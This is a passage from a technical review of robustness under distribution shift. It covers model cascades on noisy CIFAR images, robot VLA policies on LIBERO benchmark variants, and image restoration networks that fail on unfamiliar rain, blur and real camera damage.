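A system could limit the harm from damaged inputs if it could detect when its own answer was likely to be wrong. In a model cascade, for example, a small model answers when its confidence is high and passes other inputs to a larger model. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, built cascades for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the small model answers if its highest class probability is at least 0.7. Before testing, they fine-tuned the small model on clean images to be confident when it was right and to spread its probability evenly across the classes when it was wrong.

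On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small model alone was 75% accurate, the large one 94% and the cascade 92%. Under the lightest noise, the large model was 84% accurate and the small one 67%, so passing images to the large model was still well worthwhile. But the small model became worse at choosing which images to pass on. Mitra and colleagues score this choice from 0 (random) to 1 (ideal), and noise reduced the score from 0.69 to about 0.35. They estimate that this decline lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. The estimate is rough, because they also report that the cascade reached at most about 58% accuracy under noise. That is lower than either model alone, which is hard to reconcile with the small model still choosing better than at random.

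On CIFAR-100, the strongest noise reduced the cascade's accuracy from 74% to about 10%. The large model did no better than the small one, so better confidence estimates would not have helped much.

Mitra and colleagues also tested sequences of 30 frames in which the damage gradually increases. The CIFAR-10 cascade's accuracy fell to 80–85%, yet the small model passed on fewer images, 34–39% instead of about 50%. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, which an operator could mistake for robustness. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (see the theory section) found that image networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. If that had happened here, the small model would have passed on more images, so it is unsafe to base a fallback on this tendency without testing it on the damage in question.

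### Robot policies that repeat learned movements

The same test design works for robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next movements of a robot arm. The standard test is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Recent models succeed in well over 90% of attempts on its four test suites. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that objects are moved by amounts too small to see.

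*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters seven things, one at a time. Its success rates for OpenVLA, an open-source model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with an improved fine-tuning method, are averages over the four suites:

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
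| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports overall success rates of 87.8% for its own policy and about 86% for π0.5, a widely used VLA model. Its own policy succeeded 96.2% of the time with altered starting poses, where OpenVLA-OFT mostly failed. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for that policy.

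LIBERO-PRO's changes include exchanging the positions of objects and changing the task itself, for example by naming a different target. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list success rates from its public leaderboard next to those of their own policy, RageVLA, which they trained on rearranged demonstrations. Averaged over the four suites, they are:

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
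|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Object positions | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |

The pattern for the first three models suggests that they replay movements from training. Changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction doesn't change the correct movement, so a policy that replays it still succeeds. OpenVLA averages 52% across the benchmark even though it solves none of the tests that require a new movement.

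Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether robot policies replay movements from training. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on nothing at the spot where the bottle had usually stood. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path and put the dressing in the basket. Policies that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when one instruction called for both. Much of the skill survived but no longer accomplished the task, as with the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was.

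The figures for changed tasks exaggerate the problem, though. Singh and Kanjilal found that the software most people use with LIBERO-PRO gives the policy the original instruction and then checks for the new goal. They could not establish which leaderboard entries this affects. In one re-run with the correct instruction, π0.5 succeeded on 26% of changed tasks instead of 1%, but this result comes from an online discussion thread, not a paper. The same fault would invalidate the rewording test, since the policy would never receive the new wording. This may help explain why OpenVLA scores 97% on reworded instructions in LIBERO-PRO and 23% in LIBERO-Plus. However, π0.5 still succeeded 96% of the time in the re-run when it was given real paraphrases.

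### Rearranging the demonstrations

If policies replay movements because objects hardly move in the training data, moving the objects in that data should help. Singh and Kanjilal cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping, and expressed the gripper's path relative to the object involved, so that the path moved and turned with the object. They also transferred tasks to other rooms and tables and wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. They ran every new demonstration in a simulator and kept only the successful ones, about 133,000, for training.

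RageVLA also receives a list of the objects in view and their positions from a separate perception network. To check that it uses this list, Singh and Kanjilal assigned each object another object's position in the list but left the camera images correct. Success on one suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the objects were in their original places, where a replayed movement would have worked. In another test, they moved the target object 28 cm along one axis of the table, and RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. When they moved it the same distance along the other axis, the rates were 49.5% and 7%.

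The improvement is large, but it is concentrated on the factors that training varied, similar to what Geirhos and colleagues found for noise. Random placement during training can produce the exchanged positions in LIBERO-PRO, so they are hardly a distribution shift for RageVLA. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colours or textures, and their policy does worse than the older ones when object appearance changes.

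It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rearranged data, because Singh and Kanjilal did not test the data and the perception network separately. They studied their own company's system, which they trained once and tested only in simulation. The perception network learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator, and a real robot would have to get those positions some other way.

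### Changes in the middle of a task

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO alter the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) alters it when the arm first comes near the object. Each of its 8,000 cases has two runs with identical actions up to that moment. One run then continues undisturbed, while a single thing changes in the other, so the difference in success is due to the change.

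The success rates of all fourteen tested policies fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or its destination lowered success by 21 to 52 points, camera shifts and sensor noise together lowered it by 13 to 50, and new obstacles lowered it by at most about 8. As with classifiers, the absolute drop is misleading. SmolVLA, a small model, had the smallest overall drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved undisturbed. MolmoAct2 fell further, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but failed in only 20.8% of such cases.

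A camera shift could do harm because the new view is unfamiliar or because it arrives halfway through a movement. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by running the same cases with the camera moved from the start:

| Policy | Original view | Moved from the start | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

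The unfamiliar view explains most of the loss, and a later shift does less harm because the arm has already made progress. Even when the policies observed the scene more often, success remained at least 11 points lower with a change than without one at every interval tested.

Repairing images before the policy receives them helped somewhat. In 300 cases with sensor noise, Zhang and colleagues filled in missing pixels and removed noise whenever an automatic check found the image poor, without retraining X-VLA. Its success rate in these cases rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with about 67% in undisturbed runs. With the repair, X-VLA solved 33 cases it had failed with the noisy images, but failed 12 it had solved.

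### Chosen alterations and real ones

In all these tests the experimenter decides what to alter and by how much, and the results depend heavily on that decision. LIBERO-MAX tests each kind of change at two settings, and the same policy's success rates at the two can differ by as much as 36 points, partly because the settings also use different starting scenes. An alteration can even make a task impossible. Singh and Kanjilal found that when LIBERO-PRO moves an object 35 cm along one axis, the object is out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks, so no policy could score above 50%. Every LIBERO test also runs in a simulator, so its lighting and sensor noise only imitate real conditions.

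Dünkel and colleagues compared real and generated bad weather in photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on the training pictures of OOD-CV, a dataset that sets aside real pictures of objects in bad weather for testing, and tested it on both kinds. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed near 95% until the change became fairly strong, and even then it remained higher than on the real pictures. They think the real pictures also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, a test that changes only the weather is better for finding causes but will underestimate the loss of accuracy in deployment, where several changes tend to occur together. Fine-tuning on generated pictures did raise a ResNet-50's accuracy on real drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects by more than 10%, so the generated pictures have something in common with real ones. The section "Does accuracy on familiar data predict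 accuracy on new data?" discusses whether gains on simpler artificial damage also carry over to natural shifts.

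## Why restoration networks fail on damage they were not trained on

Training a classifier on one kind of noise often does little to improve its accuracy on another, and image restoration networks have a similar weakness. Developers usually train these networks by damaging clean images with a formula and adjusting the network until its output for each damaged copy is close to the original. They use formulas because matching photographs of a scene with and without the damage are hard to collect.

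Rain removal, or deraining, is a convenient example because its formula is just a sum:

$$I = B + R$$

A rainy image $I$ is the sum of the clean background $B$ and an image $R$ that contains only the rain streaks, with zeros everywhere else. The network receives $I$, and training reduces the average difference between its output and $B$. The network can do this by detecting the streaks and subtracting them, or by detecting the edges, surfaces and textures of the background and rebuilding the picture from those. If one formula produced all the training streaks, detecting that kind of streak is enough to make the training error small. But when the rain changes, a network that relies on detecting streaks finds none, subtracts nothing and returns the rainy image unchanged.

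In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed this failure in CinCGAN, a super-resolution network, which enlarges an image and fills in the missing detail. CinCGAN was trained on images with a particular mix of noise, blur and small shifts. It left images with other damage, such as frames from old films, almost unchanged. BM3D, a hand-designed denoising method from 2007, visibly changed all of them, though it also smoothed away texture. CinCGAN's failure resembles that of the denoiser in the theory section whose noise estimate drifts to zero.

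A learned correction can also harm images that don't need it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Super-Resolution Networks*, trained SRResNet, a standard super-resolution network, on images that all had a Gaussian blur of width 2. It scored 25.80 dB on new images with that blur but only 16.20 dB on images with no added blur, where its squared error was about nine times as large. It probably did worse because it sharpened images that were already sharp.

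### Internal features that separate kinds of damage

Liu, Liu and colleagues gave clean, blurred and noisy versions of the same photographs to SRGAN, a super-resolution network trained only on clean images shrunk with a standard formula. When they projected the network's internal features onto a two-dimensional map, the points formed a separate group for each version. In a ResNet-18 classifier, by contrast, the features of damaged images still grouped by the object shown.

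When the training data included noisy images, the separation between clean and noisy images shrank. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this separation with a score that rises as groups become tighter and further apart. For a larger super-resolution network, RRDB, the score was 322 after training on clean images and 14 after training that included blur and noise. The version trained on clean images reached 24.89 dB on clean test images but 17.80 dB on noisy ones.

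They infer that restoration networks learn the distribution of the damage rather than the distribution of natural images. The maps are some evidence for this, but separation is not a fault in itself, since a restorer that adapts to the noise level has to detect it somehow. A lack of separation also doesn't imply robustness. SRResNet normally adds a copy of its input to its output, so its layers only have to compute the difference. A version without this connection, trained on clean images, showed no separation even though it had not been trained on blur or noise. The score is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one network.

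### SRGA, a measure of consistency

Liu, Zhao and colleagues developed a more refined measure, SRGA, which needs no clean originals. It compares a network's features on two sets of images, usually a reference set that the network handles well and a test set with other damage:

1. Run each set through the network and record the features just before the output layer.
2. Compress each image's features to 300 numbers by principal component analysis, and pool the numbers from all images in the set.
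3. Fit a generalized Gaussian distribution to each pool. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-(|v|/\beta)^{\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ sets the shape and $\beta$ the width.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the two fitted curves.
5. Put the result on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{SRGA} = \log_{10}(D + 10^{-5}) + 5$$

The score is 0 if the two curves are identical, 3 if $D$ is about 0.01 and 4 if $D$ is about 0.1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call values below 2 good generalization and values above 3 poor. They tested two versions of SRResNet, one trained on clean images and one on blur widths from 0 to 4, as well as SwinIR, a transformer trained on a broad mix of artificial damage. The reference set was clean images:

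| Blur width | SRResNet (clean): SRGA | PSNR | SRResNet (blur 0–4): SRGA | PSNR | SwinIR: SRGA | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.87 | 0 | 25.48 | 0 | 23.62 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 24.99 | 1.69 | 25.47 | 0 | 23.63 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 22.69 | 1.57 | 25.37 | 0.95 | 23.43 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 21.18 | 2.23 | 24.82 | 1.53 | 22.89 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 20.19 | 3.36 | 22.49 | 1.91 | 22.07 |
| 6 | 4.15 | 19.17 | 3.96 | 19.51 | 2.37 | 20.62 |
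| 8 | 4.23 | 18.74 | 4.11 | 18.88 | 2.50 | 20.13 |

Training SRResNet on blurred images lowered its score on clean images by 0.4 dB and raised its score at a blur width of 2 by 2.7 dB. Nearly all of that advantage had disappeared by a width of 6, which was outside the training range. The SRGA index shows the same pattern and is computed without the original images.

But SRGA measures consistency, not quality. At a blur width of 2, SwinIR has the best SRGA, but its PSNR is about 2 dB lower than that of the SRResNet trained on blur. As the noise level rose from 25 to 50, the SRGA of a SwinIR trained to produce realistic detail improved from 2.53 to 1.68 while its PSNR kept falling, because the network turned the noise into plausible texture that was absent from the original. A network with the same output for every image would get a perfect SRGA of 0. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend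 using SRGA only to compare networks whose image quality is already similar.

### Fewer backgrounds, better rain removal

If networks fail because they learn the damage, making the background easier to learn should help. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Networks are Slacking Off*, tested this for deraining by varying the backgrounds and the rain separately. They used between 8 and 30,000 background patches of 128 × 128 pixels, taken from pictures of faces, natural scenes, comics or buildings. They trained three types of network (ResNet, UNet and SwinIR) for 250,000 steps each. The test images had new backgrounds, and their rain streaks came from a different generator but look much like the training streaks to a person.

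PSNR mixes two errors, leftover rain and damage to the background, so Gu and colleagues measured them separately. Let $M$ be 1 at pixels with a streak and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat{B}$ be the network's output. With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication,

$$E_R = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(M \odot (\hat{B} - I)\right)^2\right]}, \qquad E_B = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left((1-M) \odot (\hat{B} - B)\right)^2\right]}$$

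$E_R$ measures how much the network changed the streaks, so a higher value normally means better removal. $E_B$ is the error in the rest of the picture, so lower is better.

Networks trained on only eight patches removed much of the unfamiliar rain. Removal got worse as the number of patches grew, and with medium-range rain it had mostly failed by 256. Going from 1,024 to 30,000 patches made almost no further difference. All three types of network and all four kinds of picture showed this trend. The number of patches at which removal failed depended on how varied the training rain was, as these results for the ResNet show:

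| Range of training rain | Streak widths | Lengths | Angles | Patches at which removal dropped sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 30–31 | ±5° | 16 or fewer |
| Medium | 5, 7, 9 | 20–40 | ±30° | about 64 |
| Large | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5–60 | ±70° | more than 512 |

With 30,000 patches, even the network trained on the large range failed on the new rain.

### Learning the easier part

Gu and colleagues attribute these results to how hard the backgrounds and the rain each are to learn, because training reduces the error in whichever way is easier. When the training images have thousands of varied backgrounds but one kind of rain, the network learns to detect that rain. If there are only a handful of backgrounds, it learns the backgrounds instead and treats unfamiliar streaks as something that doesn't belong in the picture. More varied rain is harder to learn, so a network trained on it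 can still remove unfamiliar rain when the training set has more backgrounds.

The sharpness of the background images matters as well as the number of patches. In *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (2025), an extension of the 2023 paper, Hu, You and colleagues trained three SwinIR networks on 10,000 background images each, one on images of low sharpness, one on medium and one on high. The network trained on the least sharp images was the best at removing new rain throughout training, but it gradually got worse at this as the backgrounds it produced became sharper. This supports the explanation better than the experiments with eight patches do, because all three networks were trained on the same number of images. Network capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. Gu and colleagues tried three sizes of ResNet, and rain removal deteriorated at the same number of patches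 in all of them.

Nobody measured difficulty directly, which weakens the explanation. Removal failed earliest for faces and latest for comics and buildings, so if the explanation is right, faces should be the most complex backgrounds. The 2023 paper ranks faces as the least complex of the four kinds and the 2025 paper ranks them as the most complex, yet both cite the same complexity formula. The 2025 ranking fits the explanation, and the 2023 ranking may be a mistake, but the formula is weak evidence until someone establishes which ranking it gives.

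The remedy also has a price in background quality. Gu and colleagues tested the ResNet and RCDNet, a network designed for deraining, on new rain:

| Training patches and rain | ResNet: $E_R$ | $E_B$ | PSNR | RCDNet: $E_R$ | $E_B$ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000, medium | 31.2 | 10.8 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 5.4 | 28.5 |
| 64, medium | 53.3 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 45.5 | 14.8 | 25.3 |
| 512, large | – | – | – | 37.5 | 7.2 | 29.6 |
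| 256, large | 45.6 | 16.5 | 24.3 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 29.1 |
| 128, large | 51.8 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 44.7 | 13.7 | 26.1 |

Reducing the ResNet's training set to 64 patches raised $E_R$ from 31 to 53 but more than doubled the background error. Part of the rise in $E_R$ may be spurious, because $E_R$ counts any change to a streak pixel, including a wrong one. If the pixels under the streaks had errors as large as those in the background, and these errors were independent of the removal, correcting for them would lower the two $E_R$ values to about 29 and 47. Most of the improvement in rain removal therefore appears to be real.

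Gu and colleagues tried ten altered training sets on the ResNet, RCDNet and a third network, SPDNet, but only two raised PSNR. Both were for RCDNet with the large range of rain, and the better one gained 1.1 dB. Gu and colleagues regard PSNR as misleading here because a network can leave the rain in place and still score well. That is a fair criticism of PSNR as a measure of rain removal, but PSNR does measure the accuracy of the whole picture, and the low scores mean that the new errors in the background usually outweighed the benefit of removing more rain.

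Hu and colleagues also built a one-dimensional version of the problem, which shows the conflict more plainly. The clean signal is a cosine curve, $y = 10\cos(O\pi x/10)$ for $x$ between −10 and 10, so $O$ is the number of full waves. They trained small networks on pieces of the curve with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then tested them with noise of mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The mean squared error was 0.35 for the network trained on one wave and 49.8 for the network trained on eight, which is about the error of a flat line at zero.

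When the curve changed and the noise stayed the same, the results were reversed. Given eight waves, the first network still produced something close to one wave, but the second, given one wave, recovered it correctly. The first network had memorized its curve and, because its input included $x$, could reproduce it while ignoring the noisy values. A useful restorer must handle both new damage and new content, so learning the content of a small training set is not enough.

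### The cost of training on more kinds of damage

The more common remedy is to train on a wide range of damage, but this can make a network less accurate on the damage it is meant to repair. In *Crafting Training Degradation Distribution for the Accuracy-Generalization Trade-off in Real-World Super-Resolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained three networks for images with blur widths between 1.5 and 2.5. The network trained only on a width of 2 did badly at other widths. The network trained on widths from 0 to 4 worked even outside the target range, but within that range it was less accurate than the network trained on widths from 1.5 to 2.5.

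They then combined blur, noise and JPEG compression, and tested on four target ranges. The wide training range covered blur widths from 0 to 5 and noise levels from 0 to 50. Matched training used only the target range. The PSNR scores, in decibels, were:

| Target range | RCAN | SRResNet, wide | SRResNet, weighted | SRResNet, matched | RRDB, wide | RRDB, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur 0–1, noise 0–10 | 23.65 | 28.14 | 28.83 | 28.86 | 28.70 | 29.15 |
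| Blur 0.5–1.5, noise 15–25 | 18.86 | 27.01 | 27.42 | 27.44 | 27.45 | 27.75 |
| Blur 1.5–2.5, noise 5–15 | 24.22 | 27.53 | 27.89 | 27.97 | 27.91 | 28.23 |
| Blur 2.5–3.5, noise 25–35 | 16.54 | 25.34 | 25.21 | 25.59 | 25.63 | 25.84 |

SRResNet scored 0.25 to 0.72 dB lower when trained on the wide range of damage than with matched training. RCAN, a network made for one known kind of damage, scored about 4 to 9 dB below the matched SRResNet. RCAN has a different design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on too narrow a range lowers scores far more than training on too wide a range. The larger network, RRDB, lost less from the wide range than SRResNet did, at most 0.45 dB. This agrees with the one-parameter denoising example, where the compromise came from having a single setting for every noise level.

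With the weighted version, Zhang, Gu and colleagues try to get the accuracy of matched training without knowing the target range. They need about 100 damaged images from the intended use, but not the clean originals. They divide the wide range into 75 bins by blur, noise and compression, and apply each bin's damage to a separate set of clean images. They then use an existing image classifier to extract features from these images and the target images, and give the most weight in training to the bins whose features are statistically closest to those of the target images. The method is related to importance weighting, with the weights applied to types of damage.

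In the first three target ranges, weighting recovered most of the performance lost with the wide range. In the heaviest, it did 0.13 dB worse than uniform sampling, though versions with other feature networks did slightly better than uniform sampling. Narrower weights also make performance fall faster outside the target range, so the method suits a single camera model or one old film better than a service that accepts any photograph.

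### Dropout, masking and pretrained image models

Some researchers have tried to prevent overfitting by changing the training procedure instead of the damage in the training data. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal signals to zero at each training step to keep the output from depending too heavily on a few of them. Kong and colleagues proposed it for super-resolution in 2022 to improve performance on unfamiliar damage. In Zhang, Gu and colleagues' tests, Real-ESRNet scored 0.35 to 0.81 dB lower with dropout than without it in all four target ranges. However, Real-ESRNet trains on a very wide range of damage, so these tests may have included little that was unfamiliar. They are therefore weak evidence about whether dropout helps with unfamiliar damage.

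Chen and colleagues proposed masked training for denoising in 2023. It hides random parts of the input, and the network has to fill them in from the surrounding picture, so subtracting a familiar kind of noise is no longer enough. Like using fewer backgrounds, this is meant to make the network learn image content, but it doesn't give up variety in the training images.

Hu and colleagues (2025) pursued that aim with a pretrained image generator. They also revised the lesson of the 2023 paper, stating that less data is not better in general and that the balance between content and damage is what matters. Their generator, VQGAN, has an encoder that describes an image as a grid of codes from a fixed codebook and a decoder that turns the codes back into an image. VQGAN had learned its codebook from ImageNet photographs. They froze the codebook and decoder and trained only the encoder, using 10,000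 pairs of damaged and clean images. The output is therefore always a combination of patterns learned from ordinary photographs.

This method removed synthetic rain produced by a generator it had not seen in training. After training on Gaussian noise, it also removed salt-and-pepper noise, which left heavy artifacts in the output of ordinary networks. After training on Gaussian blur, it scored 29.5 dB on motion blur, about 1 dB more than a ResNet, a SwinIR and a UNet trained from scratch. The same architecture failed on new rain when trained from scratch without the codebook, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. That comparison removed both the pretraining and the codebook, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

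The evidence is weaker for rain and noise than for blur. Ordinary networks often had higher PSNR on rain and noise, partly because VQGAN slightly shifts pixels when it redraws an image. Hu and colleagues therefore relied on a vision-language model they had fine-tuned to rate how well a method removed the damage. It rated their method better in more than 90% of cases, but it did not check whether the rest of the picture remained accurate. Jinjin Gu and Chao Dong also co-wrote both deraining papers and all three super-resolution papers, so the 2025 results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

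When a restoration method uses a pretrained generator, its results depend on the images the generator was trained on. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the generator covers the kind of image being restored. The method can therefore reduce errors caused by unfamiliar damage but introduce errors caused by unfamiliar content, for example when a generator trained on everyday photographs is used to restore a medical scan.

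## Restoration networks on real photographs

The restoration experiments described so far mostly used images damaged by a formula, so the clean originals were available. A photograph taken at night on a phone has blur, noise and compression that no experimenter chose, and it has no clean original. To measure PSNR on real damage, researchers have to photograph the same scene twice to get one degraded image and one clean one.

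### Making real test pairs

For super-resolution, the photographer changes the focal length. RealSR, a 2019 dataset described in *Benefiting from Bicubically Down-Sampled Images for Learning Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (Rad, Yu and colleagues, 2020), pairs pictures taken with identical settings apart from the zoom. The zoomed-in picture records each object with more pixels and serves as the original, and the zoomed-out picture is the input.

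For denoising, the photographer changes the exposure. A long exposure at low sensor sensitivity collects plenty of light and has little noise. A short exposure at high sensitivity gives a picture of the same brightness with much more noise.

Both methods need a still scene, and even then the two pictures don't line up exactly. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Component Divide-and-Conquer for Real-World Image Super-Resolution*, used five cameras to build a larger zoom dataset, DRealSR. They matched distinctive points in the two pictures, cropped both to the same content, cut them into patches, then repeatedly realigned the patches and matched their brightness. After each round they sorted the patches by hand, because misaligned training pairs can make a network's output very blurry.

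A striped pattern shows why. Suppose the stripes repeat every $\lambda$ pixels and their brightness follows a cosine of amplitude $A$. If a perfect restoration sits $\delta$ pixels away from the reference, its mean squared error is

$$A^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi\delta}{\lambda}\right)$$

A flat grey patch has an error of $A^2/2$, which is smaller than the error of sharp but misaligned stripes when the offset $\delta$ is between $\lambda/6$ and $\lambda/2$. For stripes six pixels apart, an offset of just over one pixel is enough. Misalignment therefore lowers the scores of sharp outputs more than those of blurry ones, and a network trained on misaligned pairs learns to blur fine texture.

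### Early tests

Plötz and Roth introduced the Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND) in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017). It has 50 exposure pairs from four cameras, corrected for small shifts and changes in lighting. On its ordinary colour images, the hand-designed method BM3D, which finds similar patches in a picture and filters them together, scores 34.5 dB. The learned denoisers TNRD and DnCNN had beaten BM3D on artificial Gaussian noise, but on these images they score 33.7 dB and 32.4 dB. They were trained on noise that is independent at each pixel, whereas real sensor noise depends on the pixel's brightness and is spread over neighbouring pixels by the camera's own processing. CBDNet, also a learned denoiser, reached 38.1 dB in 2019 after training on a more realistic noise model and on real pairs.

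DRealSR gave a similar result for super-resolution. At the time, most networks learned from images shrunk by bicubic interpolation, a formula that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby ones. Wei and colleagues trained four networks, including their own, CDC, to enlarge images four times. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it:

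| Network | Bicubic → bicubic | Bicubic → DRealSR | DRealSR → DRealSR | RealSR → DRealSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet | 41.28 | 30.61 | 31.63 | 29.98 |
| EDSR | 41.49 | 30.60 | 32.03 | 30.21 |
| RRDB | 41.66 | 30.60 | 31.92 | 30.18 |
| CDC | 41.78 | 30.63 | 32.42 | 30.41 |

Plain bicubic enlargement, which involves no learning, scores 30.56 dB on the same real photographs. Networks trained on bicubically shrunk images beat it by at most 0.07 dB. CDC led SRResNet by half a decibel on bicubically shrunk images, the kind of margin that papers reported as progress, but that lead almost disappeared on real photographs.

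Training on real pairs from the same cameras added 1 to 2 dB. But networks trained on RealSR, whose pairs come from only two cameras, scored lower on DRealSR than plain enlargement did. They had probably learned the blur of particular lenses, much as the networks in the previous section learned particular artificial damage. Wei and colleagues take the lower scores to mean that DRealSR is the harder dataset, but difficulty alone would not make a useful network score lower than plain enlargement.

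Rad and colleagues proposed changing the photograph instead of the super-resolution network. One network converts a real low-resolution photograph into one that looks bicubically shrunk, and an ordinary network then enlarges it. Early versions of the converter sharpened everything, so they also trained it to return images that really were bicubically shrunk unchanged. The converter still needs real pairs for training, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar cameras.

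### Wider artificial damage

One response to these failures was to make the artificial damage more varied. BSRGAN and Real-ESRGAN, two super-resolution networks from 2021, are best known for the procedures that produced their training images.

BSRGAN's procedure starts from a clean image and draws on these operations:

1. Blur it twice, once with a Gaussian that is equally wide in all directions and once with a stretched one.
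2. Shrink it with a randomly chosen interpolation method, sometimes in two stages.
3. Add Gaussian noise, which may be the same or different in each colour channel.
4. Add simulated sensor noise by converting the picture back to approximate raw sensor values, adding noise there and repeating the camera's processing.
5. Compress it as a JPEG.

The procedure chooses the strength of each operation at random and shuffles their order, then finishes with another JPEG compression. Order matters because the operations interact. Noise added after blurring stays a fine grain, while noise added before blurring is weakened and smoothed into soft blotches. For example, a blur that averages nine pixels with equal weights cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third.

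Real-ESRGAN keeps a fixed order (blur, resize, add noise, compress) but goes through it twice, with new random settings each time. This imitates a picture that someone takes, edits, uploads and downloads again. The resizing step can enlarge or shrink the image, and the noise can be Gaussian or Poisson, with Poisson noise growing with brightness. Real-ESRGAN also applies a sinc filter, which cuts off fine detail abruptly and leaves faint ripples beside edges, as over-sharpening does.

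Another way to choose the damage is to estimate it from photographs like those the network will receive. A network also named RealSR learned from blur and noise estimated from pictures taken on three old phones. In *How Real is Real*, Deviyani, Hoplamaz and Paul (2022) asked 30 people to choose the best of five networks' outputs for one image from each of 35 sources. RealSR got 21 of the 30 votes on a phone picture but only 7 on one from Google Street View, and it added artifacts to a picture from a driving dataset. Deviyani and colleagues conclude that it does badly outside phone photography, but their totals are more favorable, since it received 537 of the 990 votes on the other 33 images. With so few images, the study can show that failures occur but not how common they are.

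### Real pairs in large numbers

The other response was to collect many more real pairs. FoundIR, a dataset from 2025, has about a million, shot by varying both the camera's settings and the conditions around it. It covers seven kinds of damage on their own and 13 combinations. WeatherBench, from the same year, adds real pairs taken in bad weather.

The two collections contain fewer distinct scenes than pairs. One team in a 2026 competition gathered 310,544 pairs from them, grouped those with an identical clean image and kept one or two from each group. That left 38,656 pairs, so each clean image had between 8 and 16 damaged versions on average. The deraining experiments in the previous section suggest that the balance between content and damage affects what a network learns, so the number of damaged versions per clean image may matter as much as the total number of pairs.

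The competition was the LoViF challenge, held twice in 2026. Entrants had to restore images with blur, low light, haze, rain or snow. For each kind of damage, the organizers supplied 4,900 training pairs and 100 test images from FoundIR and WeatherBench. The score was

$$\text{PSNR} + 10 \times \text{SSIM} - 5 \times \text{LPIPS}$$

with PSNR and SSIM computed on brightness only. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. LPIPS compares the internal features that a classifier network computes from the two images, and lower values mean greater similarity.

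*LoViF 2026 Challenge on Real-World All-in-One Image Restoration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three best teams in the first round scored 33.86, 33.58 and 32.63. *The Second LoViF 2026 Challenge on Real-World All-in-One Image Restoration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports top scores of 42.28, 41.81 and 41.40 in the second round, with the fourth team far behind at 34.81. The runner-up had a PSNR of 33.8 dB and the fifth-placed team 27.6 dB, so the fifth-placed team's squared error was about four times the runner-up's.

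These scores are weak evidence of generalization because the test and training images came from the same collections. By the definition in the first section, this is familiar data, even though the damage is real. One team in the second round found that 13 of the 100 blurred test images were almost pixel-identical to training images, and submitted the matching clean training images as its answers. Several teams inferred the kind of damage from an image's position in the test set. The winner of the first round restored the test images, added the results to its training data as if they were originals, and trained again.

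It is also unclear why three teams in the second round did so much better than the rest. All three trained on FoundIR, but so did the next five, so access to the larger dataset does not explain their lead. The leading networks may have memorized test scenes, but this is less plausible for the two with fewer than 2 million parameters than for the third, which has 8 billion.

Li and colleagues call the problem "far from solved" but do not break down the failures by type. One entrant reported that blur, low light and haze were harder than rain and snow on its validation images. Another found that a single network trained on all five kinds of degradation handled rain and snow well, while blur, low light and haze benefited more from separate networks.

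### Mixed damage and missing originals

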